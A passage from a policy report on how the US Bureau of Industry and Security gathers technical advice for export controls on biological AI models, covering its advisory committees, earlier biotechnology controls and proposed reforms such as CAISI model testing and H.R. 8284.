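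- Jacob Beal is an engineering fellow at RTX BBN Technologies, a research company owned by the defense contractor RTX. He is a computer scientist who works on synthetic biology, and his projects include software that looks for dangerous sequences in DNA orders.
- James Diggans heads policy and biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order. His company has to decide whether a customer's sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a good reason for wanting it.
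- Rocco Casagrande is a managing director for health security at Deloitte Consulting. He founded Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that tested Anthropic's chatbots for help with biological weapons before Deloitte bought it in 2024.
- Douglas Friedman is chief executive of BioMADE, an institute that Defense funds to expand American manufacturing with engineered microbes.

These four would have been more useful than the 2013 members on biological models. Beal and Diggans both worked on research in which AI tools redesigned toxins to get past DNA suppliers' screening software, and on the patch that followed. Either could have told BIS why a list of named pathogens is a poor guide to what a protein-design model might produce. Casagrande had practical experience of capability evaluation, which doesn't appear in any published profile of BIS's own biological staff. Friedman would know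 how hard it is to get from a promising design to production in quantity.

The other seven came from machine-tool, chemical and engineering companies, a law firm, and Danaher, which makes laboratory instruments. None of the 11 worked at a university, and none seems to have come from a leading developer of biological models, so METAC would have had to look outside its membership for someone who had trained a large protein or genome model.

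No public record shows that METAC ever advised on biological models. The job titles also don't show when each of the four members joined, so some may have attended few meetings or none.

### Where the machine-learning specialists sat

The machine-learning specialists were on BIS's Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC). Three of the ten members listed in March 2026 were computer science professors who work on AI. Artur Dubrawski of Carnegie Mellon University has applied machine learning to health problems, including detecting disease outbreaks in data. Brad Hayes of the University of Colorado Boulder works on robots that cooperate with people. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan is known for research on AI systems that bargain and compete.

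Of these, Dubrawski's experience is closest to what a reviewer of biological models would need, but finding an outbreak in hospital data is very different from judging a protein design. Three other members were academics in engineering or materials science, and the remaining four worked for General Dynamics, Qualcomm, Lockheed Martin and Applied Materials. None was evidently a biologist.

ETTAC also had many empty seats. Its charter at the time allowed 40 members from outside government. BIS called for applications to its committees in spring 2024, with a June 11 deadline, and was still "actively recruiting" for ETTAC that October, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeking New Members for Emerging Tech TAC* (2024).

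The Information Systems committee might have known more about AI models, since its remit included computers. It would have been the natural adviser on the January 2025 entry for model weights, and BIS might have consulted it instead of METAC on biological models if it had put them in the same category as the weights. In August 2026, BIS's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC)* page listed the membership only as "Coming soon", so it is unclear whether any member specialized in machine learning.

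Expertise in biology and machine learning was thus split between different committees. METAC's charter allowed it to work with ETTAC, in coordination with the BIS employee who oversaw METAC. A joint session of Diggans, Casagrande and Dubrawski could have covered most of the scientific questions that the protein-design application raises, but not questions about the university itself, because the outside members had no routine access to intelligence about particular recipients.

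### Open sessions that lasted seconds

For years, anyone could attend or dial in to the public part of a committee meeting, which could last for hours. BIS sharply shortened these sessions in 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* reported that the public sessions of the last five meetings had each lasted less than a minute, with all lines muted. Going by BIS's calendar, METAC's August 7 meeting was one of the five.

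BIS told some members that it planned to limit most public sessions to 15 minutes and hold them online only. Officials would also need senior leaders' approval before giving updates. Industry observers and officials linked the changes to a June meeting of the Regulations and Procedures committee, where a BIS employee had told the audience about a possible rule on subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List. The public session of the committee's next meeting, in September, lasted 36 seconds.

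Matthew Borman, a senior BIS official until 2025, said that apart from written comments on rules, there was "no other set mechanism" for this kind of dialogue. Another former official remembered two freight forwarders who dialed in and asked questions that the committee's own members might not have thought of.

Felice Laird, a trade compliance consultant who had spoken at the meetings, was less sure of their value. Senior BIS leaders rarely attended, and she couldn't tell whether BIS acted on what it heard. In June 2025 she had urged BIS to replace the AI Diffusion Rule or formally revoke it, but never got a reply.

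The loss could matter more for biological models than for established industries. A university group that trained a genome model would be unlikely to have a member on any committee, but it could have used an open session to explain how a proposed definition would affect ordinary research. Written comments can come too late. BIS issued both the AI Diffusion Rule and its repeal as interim final rules, so it asked for comments on text it had already adopted.

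By 2026 the 15-minute session was standard enough to appear in an official notice. BIS allotted 15 minutes of a seven-hour day to public comments and industry presentations at the June ETTAC meeting. In November, *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) still described Commerce as engaging less with industry.

### What happened to METAC

People outside the government can't be sure whether METAC still exists. BIS canceled all seven committee meetings on its calendar from October 2025 onward, including METAC's on October 16 and November 6. The government shutdown that began on October 1 probably explains the first six cancellations, but it ended before the seventh meeting, which the Regulations and Procedures committee was due to hold on December 9.

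BIS filed METAC's charter on October 19, 2023, for two years, and no later charter seems to be public. If BIS didn't renew it, METAC legally ended on October 19, 2025, during the shutdown. The supplement requires Commerce to consult a committee before extending or terminating it, but BIS had canceled the meeting scheduled for three days before that date, so the charter may well have lapsed by accident.

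But METAC's page was still on BIS's website in August 2026, long after that date. At that time, BIS listed a twelfth member, a trade lawyer from TE Connectivity, who was missing from the April version. Either someone had updated the membership of a committee with no known charter, or one of the two versions was out of date.

The general list of committees did shrink, from six entries at the end of May 2026 to apparently only two by early June. In November, BIS's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* still listed only ETTAC and a new Deregulation and Simplification committee, and showed no planned meetings. The Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees*, a page on its website in September, included METAC and the other missing committees without marking them as terminated.

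| Committee | Last known charter runs to | On BIS's list, November 2026 | On Commerce's list, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Technology (ETTAC) | August 2028 | Yes | Yes |
| Materials and Equipment (METAC) | October 2025 | No | Yes |
| Information Systems | June 2027 | No | Yes |
| Regulations and Procedures | 2026 | No | Yes |
| Deregulation and Simplification | None known | Yes | No |

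The Commerce list deserves some weight because it records terminations. It shows that Commerce closed 14 committees on February 28, 2025, and that a presidential subcommittee on export administration ended that September. It does not mark METAC as terminated. But the list omits the Deregulation and Simplification committee, so Commerce may not have updated it for BIS's latest changes.

Expired charters can't explain every committee's disappearance from BIS's list either. BIS's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2025) was valid until June 2027, but that committee disappeared from the list before then. BIS therefore seems to have made a deliberate choice about at least some of the committees, perhaps to close them, suspend them, or move their work to ETTAC. An agency that wants to merge or re-establish such a committee must first consult the General Services Administration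 (GSA), which oversees advisory committees. No published notice of a merger or termination has been found.

The change would fit a wider pattern. The second Trump administration terminated more than 100 science-focused federal committees, according to a count by the journal *Nature* cited in KNAU's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). The White House said such committees "were found to be redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective" but didn't explain particular cases. METAC may not be among those *Nature* counted.

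Although the legal position for biological models is less clear, in practice BIS has no visibly active committee for biological items. METAC has held no publicly known meeting since August 2025, though its members may still advise BIS informally.

The Deregulation and Simplification committee won't fill the gap. BIS describes the committee's job as advising on ways to streamline procedures and simplify the rules. In August 2026, the membership section of BIS's *Deregulation and Simplification Technical Advisory Committee (DASTAC)* contained only the words "Coming soon".

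### ETTAC's new charter

That leaves ETTAC, which Congress requires BIS to have. BIS filed a new charter for it on August 6, 2026. The *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* gives examples of fields in which members should have expertise, including biotechnology, artificial intelligence, quantum technology, advanced manufacturing and computing. BIS is to choose members with the relevant expertise "as appropriate", so it could appoint several biologists or none.

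ETTAC's task is to identify technologies that may emerge over the next five to ten years and advise on controlling them. Its charter does not mention biological weapons, whereas METAC's rested on a formal finding that items which might contribute to nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons were hard to evaluate. ETTAC would be an odd place to discuss a new pathogen for entry 1C351, but biological models are close to what Congress intended it to consider. In the notice for the June 2026 meeting, BIS encouraged participants to identify emerging technologies "that are not currently controlled, but should be."

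BIS seems to expect ETTAC to do more. The previous charter, from 2024, said ETTAC could work with the committees for particular industries, including materials and information systems. The new charter leaves that out and raises the maximum membership to 50. Both changes would make sense if BIS meant ETTAC to absorb the other committees, though neither proves it.

ETTAC's meetings have been irregular. Both charters say it should meet at least every 120 days. BIS's calendar lists a meeting on August 1, 2025, and a canceled one that November. If ETTAC did not meet between the August meeting and June 2, 2026, the gap was ten months.

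The biggest change is in security clearance. The 2024 charter required members to be able to qualify for a Secret clearance. The new charter requires them to hold or obtain either a Top Secret clearance with access to especially sensitive intelligence or a Q clearance, the Energy Department's equivalent for nuclear secrets. Someone whose clearance is pending can take part only in work that their current clearance covers. The charter also requires a nondisclosure agreement.

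A higher clearance would let members discuss intelligence on foreign weapons programs, which could help them decide which model abilities are most worrying. But few biologists at universities or small companies have one. Getting a clearance can take many months and a lot of paperwork, so a professor who designs proteins might reasonably decline an unpaid position that requires one.

The rule favors people who are already cleared, such as employees of defense contractors. It could also favor scientists at the national laboratories, many of whom hold Q clearances. If BIS recruited a protein designer from Lawrence Livermore, the committee would gain the kind of expert who is hardest to reach through license review. None of the March 2026 members came from a national laboratory, but BIS may have appointed new members since.

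### Whose interests the members represent

Advisers from industry have a conflict of interest because they help decide which of their employers' products need a license. The system openly accepts this by having outside members serve as representatives, who under the 2024 ETTAC charter present the "views and interests" of an organization or industry. They are not special government employees, who are outside experts that count as part-time officials and must follow federal conflict-of-interest rules.

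At the Materials committee's 2013 meeting, Clara Zahradnik, a committee member from DuPont, and a colleague gave a presentation on Mexico's application to join the Australia Group. If the group admitted it, exports of certain chemicals to Mexico would need less licensing, but only after BIS updated its country chart. DuPont warned that a delay could cost it sales and asked BIS to update the chart quickly.

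The request was self-interested but fairly harmless. BIS would have had to update the chart anyway, every American exporter to Mexico stood to benefit, and the minutes recorded what DuPont wanted and why. Advice that officials can't easily check is more worrying. A company that tells BIS its foreign rivals already sell an equivalent product may be right, and may know the market better than anyone in government, but it also gains if BIS believes it.

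For biological models, that would be the question of substitutes, which the protein-design application also raises. A developer on the committee would know which free models were nearly as good as the one BIS proposed to control. If the developer sold a controlled model, it would have a reason to exaggerate how good the free ones were. A developer whose models were too weak to be controlled might understate it.

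METAC's biological members had interests too, though less direct ones. Twist Bioscience sells DNA to people who design proteins, so a strict control on models might reduce its orders. But a control on models might also save the company work if it replaced tighter rules for DNA suppliers. If BIS required companies to test their models before applying for a license, consultancies like Deloitte could sell the testing. These interests don't show that any member gave slanted advice, and BIS could have allowed for them because each member's employer was public.

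The limit on terms provides some protection, but less than it seems to, because it covers only consecutive years. Eric McClafferty, a trade lawyer at Kelley Drye, attended the 2013 meeting as a member of the Materials committee and was on METAC's list in 2026. Long-serving members have knowledge that newcomers lack, but BIS may hear from the same people for a decade or more.

The best argument for accepting these conflicts is that industry has much of the knowledge. At the 2013 meeting, a member from Toray Composites America, which makes carbon fiber, explained each step of its production to officials, from the raw fiber to the resin-coated sheets that customers buy. BIS controls some of these materials and the technology for making them. Whoever drafts a control needs to know where in the production process it can sensibly apply, and few people learn that without working for a manufacturer.

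The argument is weaker for biological models, because much of the expertise is in universities and nonprofit institutes, and some is in the government's laboratories. BIS could find advisers who understand these models and have no product to protect. They would have interests too, particularly in being able to publish, but a committee with both kinds of member could check what each told it. METAC had no university members in April 2026, while ETTAC had six in March, none of whom appeared to be a biologist.

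Openness used to be another safeguard, because competitors and critics could hear at least part of what members told BIS and respond to it. The 36-second session removed most of that safeguard. ETTAC, the one technical committee that BIS still has to keep, is also exempt from the requirement to publish its records. A biotechnology company that disagreed with ETTAC's advice on biological models might not know what the advice had been until BIS issued a rule.

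All this assumes that the committees have influence. Laird doubted that BIS acted on what it heard in open sessions, and BIS doesn't have to follow a committee's recommendations or explain why it hasn't. If BIS mostly ignores the committees, their members' expertise and conflicts of interest both have little effect. The published minutes don't show how much influence the committees have, because they normally discuss planned list changes in closed session.

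## How BIS gathered advice for two earlier biotechnology controls

BIS must publish a rule whenever it changes the control list, and it usually explains its reasons. Two of these rules were closely related to biological AI models. In 2021 BIS began controlling software that helps machines build DNA. In January 2025 it began controlling two kinds of laboratory instrument, partly because they produce data that could be used to train AI.

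### Software for DNA synthesizers

The software control began with a general request for ideas in November 2018, when BIS asked the public which emerging technologies it should control under section 1758 of the 2018 Act. Biotechnology was one of the 14 categories it named. BIO (2019), the main trade association for American biotechnology companies, urged Commerce to study how each possible control would affect domestic research and investment before proposing it. None of the 36 comments BIS received on biotechnology specifically addressed the software it later controlled, so the idea seems to have come from somewhere else, and BIS has not said where.

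BIS published its proposal two years later as *Commerce Control List* (2020). The new entry, 2D352, would cover software "for the operation of" certain nucleic acid assemblers and synthesizers, which are machines that make DNA or RNA, if the software could also design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. BIS already controlled the machines if they were at least partly automated and could make continuous stretches of more than 1,500 bases in a single run with an error rate below 5%. BIS was concerned that someone with the software could generate a pathogen or toxin without obtaining a controlled organism or its genes.

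In the proposal, BIS also explained how officials are supposed to identify an emerging technology. They use public and classified information, as well as information from ETTAC and the committee that reviews foreign investment in US companies. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread. BIS did not report what ETTAC or any department had said about this software. It referred questions about the control to Dr. Wesley Johnson in its chemical and biological division.

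BIS gave the public 45 days to comment. It asked how advanced such software was in the United States and abroad, and whether the definition would cover programs with almost no harmful use. It expected only about 15 extra license applications a year, but it knew that many American university and military laboratories used the software. It also expected that foreign students and staff would need licenses for the related technology.

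Four respondents commented, and BIS answered them in the final rule, published in the Federal Register (2021) on October 5. Most of their points were legal or commercial. One respondent argued that section 1758 covers only "technology" in the EAR's narrow sense, which excludes software. BIS disagreed. Another believed that State's arms regulations already controlled the software, and BIS replied that they did not. Respondents also wanted other countries to adopt the same control, and one feared damage to trade and research with allies. By then the Australia Group had agreed to the control, so BIS could answer that exports to the Group's members would generally not need a license.

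Two comments were more technical. One supported the control because manufacturers of benchtop DNA synthesizers might build screening for dangerous sequences into the machine's software, and anyone who could easily get that software might work out how to bypass the screening. BIS had not given this reason itself, but wrote that these views supported and expanded on its own rationale.

The other technical comment objected to the words "capable of" because a product might be able to make a controlled item without its exporter knowing, even if this had nothing to do with the product's main purpose. BIS replied that the "consensus of the interagency process" favored the phrase, and that a control limited to software designed for generating pathogens and toxins would be "far too narrow". This reply is the only record of what the other departments contributed to the wording, and BIS didn't name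 them or describe their reasoning.

BIS did change a different part of the definition. The proposal covered software "for the operation of" the machines, while the final entry covers software "designed for" them. This may have partly met the objection, since the software must at least have been written with these machines in mind. But "designed for" was also the Australia Group's wording, and BIS did not explain the change, so the comment may have had no effect.

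The objection would be much stronger against a control on biological models. A programmer who writes software to design genetic elements for a synthesizer knows that it can do so, but the developer of a large genome model may not know what it can do with a virus, because nobody has tested it. If BIS followed its 2021 reasoning, it would define dangerous models by their capabilities, and exporters would need to know which tests to run. Entry 2D352 probably doesn't cover the hypothetical company's protein-design model, since the company did not design it for a DNA synthesizer.

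The Australia Group had the most visible influence on the rule. Its members provisionally accepted the control at a virtual meeting in May 2021, then adopted it under a "silence procedure", in which a decision stands unless a member objects by a set date. BIS presented the final rule as carrying out that decision. Sidley's *New BIS Controls Added for Biotech Software Could Trigger CFIUS Filing* (2021) noted that BIS had proposed the control before the Group acted. The 2018 Act requires the State Department to propose newly identified technologies to the relevant international groups, so the United States probably brought the idea to the Group.

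The Group also gives BIS access to other governments' scientists. When BIS (2024) added the nerve poison neosaxitoxin to the control list, it relied on the Group's finding that the poison was highly toxic and heat-resistant. BIS published no comparable finding about the synthesizer software, although the Group's members may well have discussed one.

### Laboratory instruments that supply data for AI

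The second control took effect on the day BIS published it, January 16, 2025, as an interim final rule titled *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology To Address Dual Use Concerns About Biotechnology* (2025). It created entry 3A069, which covers two kinds of instrument:

- Flow cytometers measure several characteristics of individual cells at once. BIS controlled those with 26 or more detectors or channels, and those specially designed for spectral analysis. It controlled cell sorters on the same terms.
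- Liquid chromatography mass spectrometers separate and identify molecules. BIS controlled those specially designed for top-down proteomics, in which researchers study whole proteins without first cutting them into pieces.

A companion entry, 3E069, covers the technology for developing and producing these instruments. BIS excluded instruments that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared as medical devices.

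BIS was worried about the data the instruments generate. The instruments are not weapons and don't produce pathogens, but BIS argued that they generate large, high-quality biological datasets suitable for developing AI and biological design tools, which some countries could use to train AI for military purposes. Its examples were human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, new synthetic materials and "possibly biological weapons". BIS added in a press release, *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025), that "evidence suggests" certain countries were pursuing this strategy. It did not publish the evidence, which may be classified.

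The public record has less about who advised BIS on this rule than it does for the synthesizer software. In the press release, Alan Estevez, then the under secretary who ran BIS, said that BIS and its "interagency partners" had assessed biotechnology among other critical technologies. BIS did not name the departments, mention any advisory committee, or present the rule as an Australia Group decision. It referred questions to Theodore Curtin, director of its chemical and biological division, so scientists there probably helped write the rule.

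BIS relied on its general powers under the 2018 Act for this rule, not on section 1758, so it did not have to take the steps section 1758 requires, which are to consider ETTAC's information and ask for public comment first. In December 2026, the list of section 1758 controls on BIS's *Emerging Technology Division* page included the synthesizer software but not entry 3A069.

The instruments also fell outside METAC's stated scope, because BIS describes the committee as advising on categories 0, 1 and 2 of the control list and put the instruments in category 3, which covers electronics. By 2026, METAC had a member from Danaher, whose subsidiaries make flow cytometers and mass spectrometers. Someone in that position could have told BIS how many detectors an ordinary hospital instrument has, though she would also have had a commercial interest in the answer. BIS has not said whether it asked her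 or any other member.

BIS did not explain why it chose 26 detectors, and an outsider can't tell whether the number came from a military assessment, a survey of what foreign companies sell, or a gap between two product lines. An exporter can still apply the test easily from the instrument's specifications.

Most license reviews under the entry would need little knowledge of AI. Exports to a group of close allies need no license. For China and certain other destinations, reviewers start from a presumption of denial. In the remaining cases, they ask whether the instrument would contribute significantly to a country's military potential. BIS expected about 1,170 more licenses a year, more than four-fifths of the number it approved in its whole biological group in fiscal 2017. The new entry could add greatly to the chemical and biological division's work if the same staff handle it.

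### When comments arrive

BIS took comments on the instrument control until March 17, 2025, two months after it took effect. As of late November 2026, BIS does not seem to have issued a final version or directly amended the control's entry, 3A069. However, *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) removed Cambodia from the group of countries under a US arms embargo. Entry 3A069 uses that group to set some of its license requirements, so the change probably eased exports of the instruments to Cambodia.

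Comments that arrive after a control takes effect can still matter. In April 2024, BIS issued an interim final rule with new license requirements for firearms. It rescinded nearly all of them in September 2025, and *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* describes BIS as "informed by public comments". Manufacturers had estimated that the restrictions would cost them hundreds of millions of dollars a year in lost sales. But a new administration had taken office in the meantime, so the comments may not have been decisive. The manufacturers also supplied a cost estimate, which companies are well placed to make and have every reason to send.

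Technical knowledge is harder to get through public comments. The 2018 request produced nothing on synthesizer software, probably because people rarely write to a regulator about a control that nobody has proposed. The 2020 proposal drew a useful point about benchtop machines because it gave readers a specific definition to comment on. For a biological model, BIS would probably learn most by publishing a draft definition and proposed tests before the control took effect. University researchers could then tell it which harmless models the definition would cover.

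If BIS publishes a draft control on AI models, a developer could post its model weights online during the comment period, and BIS would have no practical way to get them back. The risk is smaller for equipment such as flow cytometers, because a manufacturer might rush shipments before a deadline but couldn't supply every potential customer. BIS might therefore prefer to issue an interim final rule for models, as it did with the AI Diffusion Rule. It could also show a draft to its advisers in confidence. BIS planned to do this in 2020 by sending technical advisory committee members a notice on foundational technologies for feedback before publication, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Preparing to Publish Emerging Tech Controls* (2020).

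That plan is also a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the missing record. Committee members may have discussed drafts of the synthesizer rule, the instrument rule or both, and BIS does not normally publish such discussions. The departments' scientists may also have contributed a great deal to the interagency consensus that BIS reported in a single sentence.

### The Emerging Technology Steering Committee

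BIS now has a regular way to collect the departments' advice on list decisions. *Emerging Technology and Foreign Technology Analysis*, a set of BIS slides by Gonzalez and Koren, describes the Emerging Technology Steering Committee, an interagency group of officials separate from ETTAC. BIS's Emerging Technology Division, which Tara Gonzalez directed, chairs the committee, and the reviewing departments are its core members.

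Every committee member is expected to suggest technologies that might need controls under section 1758. Each department finds specialists among its own staff to attend meetings on their subjects. When the committee takes up an item, a small interagency group evaluates it in full, aiming to draft a proposed rule for public comment and, where appropriate, a proposal to an international group such as the Australia Group. Gonzalez and Koren call participation by the intelligence agencies "critical" and want other agencies to join, particularly those that fund research.

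This arrangement could reach people license review tends to miss. The National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of biomedical research, could help draft a control on biological models, although its parent department, HHS, has no standing right to see a license application. The Energy Department could send a protein designer from Lawrence Livermore. The small group could also wait while a laboratory tested some models, because no 30-day deadline applies.

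It is unclear whether the committee worked on either control, because the slides do not give its starting date and it may not have existed in 2020. Another set of BIS slides, *Biological Controls* by Curtin, Johnston and Gonzalez, describes the Emerging Technology Division as the product of a reorganization meant to formalize work BIS was already doing.

The committee seems to meet a need that BIS had felt for some time. At a meeting in April 2022, Thea Rozman Kendler, who headed Export Administration, told ETTAC, "Please help us understand where we need to be looking for emerging technologies," according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Having Trouble Identifying Specific Emerging Tech, Official Says* (2022). BIS had issued 38 emerging technology controls by then, but a congressional commission had accused it of failing in this part of its job.

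Gonzalez and Koren give one example of ETTAC's advice, about chips that can withstand radiation. ETTAC reviewed the controls on its own initiative, concluded that they were right for chips built to resist radiation, and suggested further review of chips that only tolerate it. In October 2024, BIS proposed a license exception for commercial space activities that excluded both kinds of chip. The slides present the advice and the proposal together, which suggests that the advice influenced the proposal. This is the clearest published case of an advisory committee's technical advice influencing a rule, but it concerned electronics, where ETTAC had members from the industry. ETTAC planned to make biotechnology one of its four subjects for 2025, but no advice on it has been published.

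BIS controlled automated peptide synthesizers, machines that make short chains of amino acids, in December 2024, after the Australia Group agreed to control them. Newer machines can make chains of more than 200 amino acids, according to Curtin and colleagues. The protein toxins on the control list average about 300, but conotoxins have only 10 to 100, so direct synthesis was becoming a realistic way to make some toxins. The entry covers machines that are at least partly automated and can make peptides at a scale of 1 millimole or more, a threshold based on quantity, although much of BIS's case had been about peptide length.

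Gonzalez and Koren present the committee's review under six headings, with notes on the synthesizers under each. The table's last column applies the same headings to the fictional company's protein-design model.

| Heading | BIS's notes on peptide synthesizers | What officials would need for a protein-design model |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, maturity and adoption | Commercial product, partly of US origin, used in several industries | A description of the model and its users |
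| National security concerns | Could be a simpler way to make toxins than growing them | Tests of harmful abilities, and biologists to interpret the results |
| Export controls review | Toxins controlled but synthesizers not; clear parameters would make a control enforceable | A feature that separates dangerous models from ordinary ones |
| Applications and enabling technologies | Several dozen peptide drugs on the market; machines rely on software, reagents and robotics | Uses in drug research, and the data and computing needed for retraining |
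| US industrial landscape | A number of US makers; world market of about $780 million in 2023, including services | A survey of developers, many of them universities that give models away |
| Foreign availability | Companies in Britain and Sweden sell them | A comparison with free models, repeated as new ones appear |

Officials could fill in most of the last column with ordinary research. The national security row needs capability evaluation, and the export controls row depends on it, because nobody can choose a cutoff without knowing which models are dangerous.

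### Measurable features

For both controls, BIS relied on features that a product's maker already knows, such as the number of detectors in a cytometer or the machine that a program is meant to run. It did not have to evaluate a trained model for either one. BIS justified the instrument rule by pointing to AI, but it only had to judge that the instruments' data would be useful for training. It published no analysis of what a model trained on those data could do.

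The instrument rule shows that BIS will act on the link between data and model abilities, which is also the basis for the data tiers that Bloomfield and colleagues propose. But the rule and the tiers cover different data, since flow cytometers mostly measure cells, not viruses, and BIS was mainly concerned with military advantage in general. Applying entry 3A069 correctly would not necessarily teach a reviewer which data make a model dangerous.

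BIS has controlled AI software under section 1758 once, in January 2020. That control also depended on the software's purpose, covering software specially designed to train a type of neural network to analyze satellite images and similar data automatically. BIS let the temporary control expire in January 2023 after the United States failed to win agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods. Of the 47 section 1758 controls, it was the only one BIS adopted without the agreement of an international group.

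BIS's experience with biology is narrower than the 47 controls suggest. Curtin and colleagues count 31 of them as chemical or biological, and all 31 went through the Australia Group. But 24 are individual chemicals that BIS added on a single day in June 2020, and four are marine toxins. The other three cover the synthesizer software, peptide synthesizers, and single-use chambers for growing cultures. An expert who had worked on all of these controls would know a lot about toxins and laboratory equipment, but would never have had to decide how well a model must perform on a test before its exporter needs a license.

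## Proposals for supplying the missing expertise

BIS could look for people with that kind of experience in at least five places. A bill before Congress would rebuild the advisory committees, and BIS has asked for money to hire technical staff. CAISI, the Commerce office that evaluates AI models, has already tested the safeguards on a model that BIS briefly controlled. The other two options are to give HHS a permanent seat in license review and to sign standing agreements with the national laboratories. No bill appears to propose either one, but each would address a gap in the current system.

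| Proposal | Knowledge it would mainly add | Decisions it would help most | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the advisory committees by statute | Biological threat assessment; some machine-learning engineering | List decisions | Congress |
| Have CAISI test models for BIS | Capability evaluation | License decisions, and the thresholds in list entries | Commerce, with money from Congress |
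| Give HHS a standing seat | Biological threat assessment | License decisions | The President or Congress |
| Use the national laboratories under agreement | Capability evaluation; machine-learning engineering; biological threat assessment | License decisions, and some list decisions | Commerce and Energy |
| Hire scientists at BIS | Whatever BIS hires for | Both | BIS, with money from Congress |

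None of the five would add much knowledge of end users, which license review already gathers better than anything else.

### Rebuilding the advisory committees by statute

Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 8284, the *Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act* (2026), on April 15, 2026. The bill would require Commerce to appoint eight technical advisory committees, covering computing and information systems (including AI), biotechnologies, automation, aerospace and space, advanced materials, weapons of mass destruction, emerging and foundational technologies, and regulations and procedures. Biology would have its own committee, instead of sharing one with machine tools and nuclear materials as it did on METAC.

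Senators Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced a Senate bill with the same title, S. 4835, on June 18. Two days earlier, McCaul had drafted much the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The three measures are not identical, but all include a biotechnology committee, three-year terms and nondisclosure agreements.

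| | H.R. 8284, as introduced | S. 4835 | McCaul amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the seats | One-third each for national security experts, industry specialists and academics | The sponsors announced no formula | The same three groups, in no set proportion |
| Reports to Congress | Minutes within 30 days of each meeting, and a yearly assessment | The sponsors promised reports but gave no details | A yearly assessment only |
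| Latest known status | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version, 43–1 | With the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026 | Unclear whether the House adopted it |

*Cramer, Kim Introduce Legislation to Ensure American Export Security*, from Senator Kevin Cramer's office, reports the House committee vote. The Senate bill's status comes from the bill tracker Modern Action. The House committee amended H.R. 8284, so the bill's final terms may differ from those in the table.

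The equal split would change the committees more than the new subject headings would. METAC had no university members in April 2026, though universities build many of the leading biological models. If Commerce appointed 12 people to the biotechnology committee, four would have to be academics, and BIS could choose some who had trained a protein or genome model. The McCaul amendment would let BIS meet its requirement with one.

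The bill would still put biology and machine learning in separate committees, since it assigns AI to the computing committee. A biological AI model could also concern the committees on weapons of mass destruction and emerging technologies, and each might leave it to another. Commerce could solve this by using its power under the bill to create subcommittees, such as one on biological models with members from both fields.

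The committees would mainly help with list decisions. Their duties would include advising on "technical parameters for export controls". For a biological model, that means recommending what test score or type of training data should trigger a license requirement. They would also advise on licensing procedures, so they could rewrite the questions BIS asks exporters. Members would have no right to see the protein-design company's application.

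The main objection is that Congress can require BIS to have committees but can't make it take their advice. The bill sets no minimum size, so BIS could comply by appointing three people to a committee. It does require each committee to meet at least every 120 days, but a committee can do that for years without changing a rule.

The bill would partly address this by requiring every committee to send its assessment and recommendations each year to State, Defense, Energy and two congressional committees as well as to Commerce. At present, BIS can ignore a committee's advice without anyone outside the bureau knowing what it was. Under the bill, if the biotechnology committee recommended a control and BIS did nothing, a Defense official could raise the subject in the interagency group that proposes new controls, and a member of Congress could ask about it at a hearing. The advice might still never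 reach companies that would disagree with it.

The requirement to have a biotechnology committee might not be permanent. H.R. 8284 would let Commerce add committees or adjust their subjects after two years. The McCaul amendment would also let it change the number of committees, which would allow a future secretary to merge biology back into a committee like METAC.

Time is also short for all three. In June, O'Kane's *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026) reported that the next step for H.R. 8284 was a vote of the full House. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) noted that the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, with Democrats taking control of both chambers. Bills that have not passed by then lapse. Congress was still negotiating the defense bill in mid-November. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman urged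 it to leave out all new export-control mandates, though the three he named concern chips. H.R. 8284 passed committee 43–1, so its sponsors could reasonably expect support if they introduced it again.

### Having CAISI test models for BIS

CAISI is the part of Commerce closest to having the capability evaluators that BIS lacks. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan put it in charge of evaluating the most advanced AI systems for national security risks, including biological ones, together with agencies that have relevant expertise. It works through voluntary agreements with developers. By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

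Most of the models CAISI was set up to test are general. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, published by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Melissa Hopkins argued that a few biological models also deserve CAISI's attention. She wrote that general models mostly increase the number of people who could make a known pathogen, while some biological models could also make a weapon more harmful by helping to design a pathogen that evades existing vaccines and treatments.

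Size would be a poor way to choose which models to test. Evo 2, which Hopkins described as the largest biological model at the time, has 40 billion parameters and took about 2.25 × 10^24 operations to train, less than a fortieth of the 10^26 threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule. She suggested that CAISI also consider a model's training data, how general it is, and how easily it works with other models. She expected very few models to qualify for testing. If that is still true, an office with a small staff could manage the work.

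CAISI could test the model to answer some of the hardest questions about the protein-design application, such as whether the company's results are informative about harmful abilities and how the model compares with free ones. It could also help with a list decision by running the same tests on many models and showing BIS how many ordinary research tools a proposed threshold would catch.

#### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

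BIS has already made one decision about AI models that involved CAISI. On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against hacking, and Mythos 5, for selected cybersecurity partners, had fewer. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Three days after the release, Commerce told Anthropic by letter that any foreign person would need a license to use either model.

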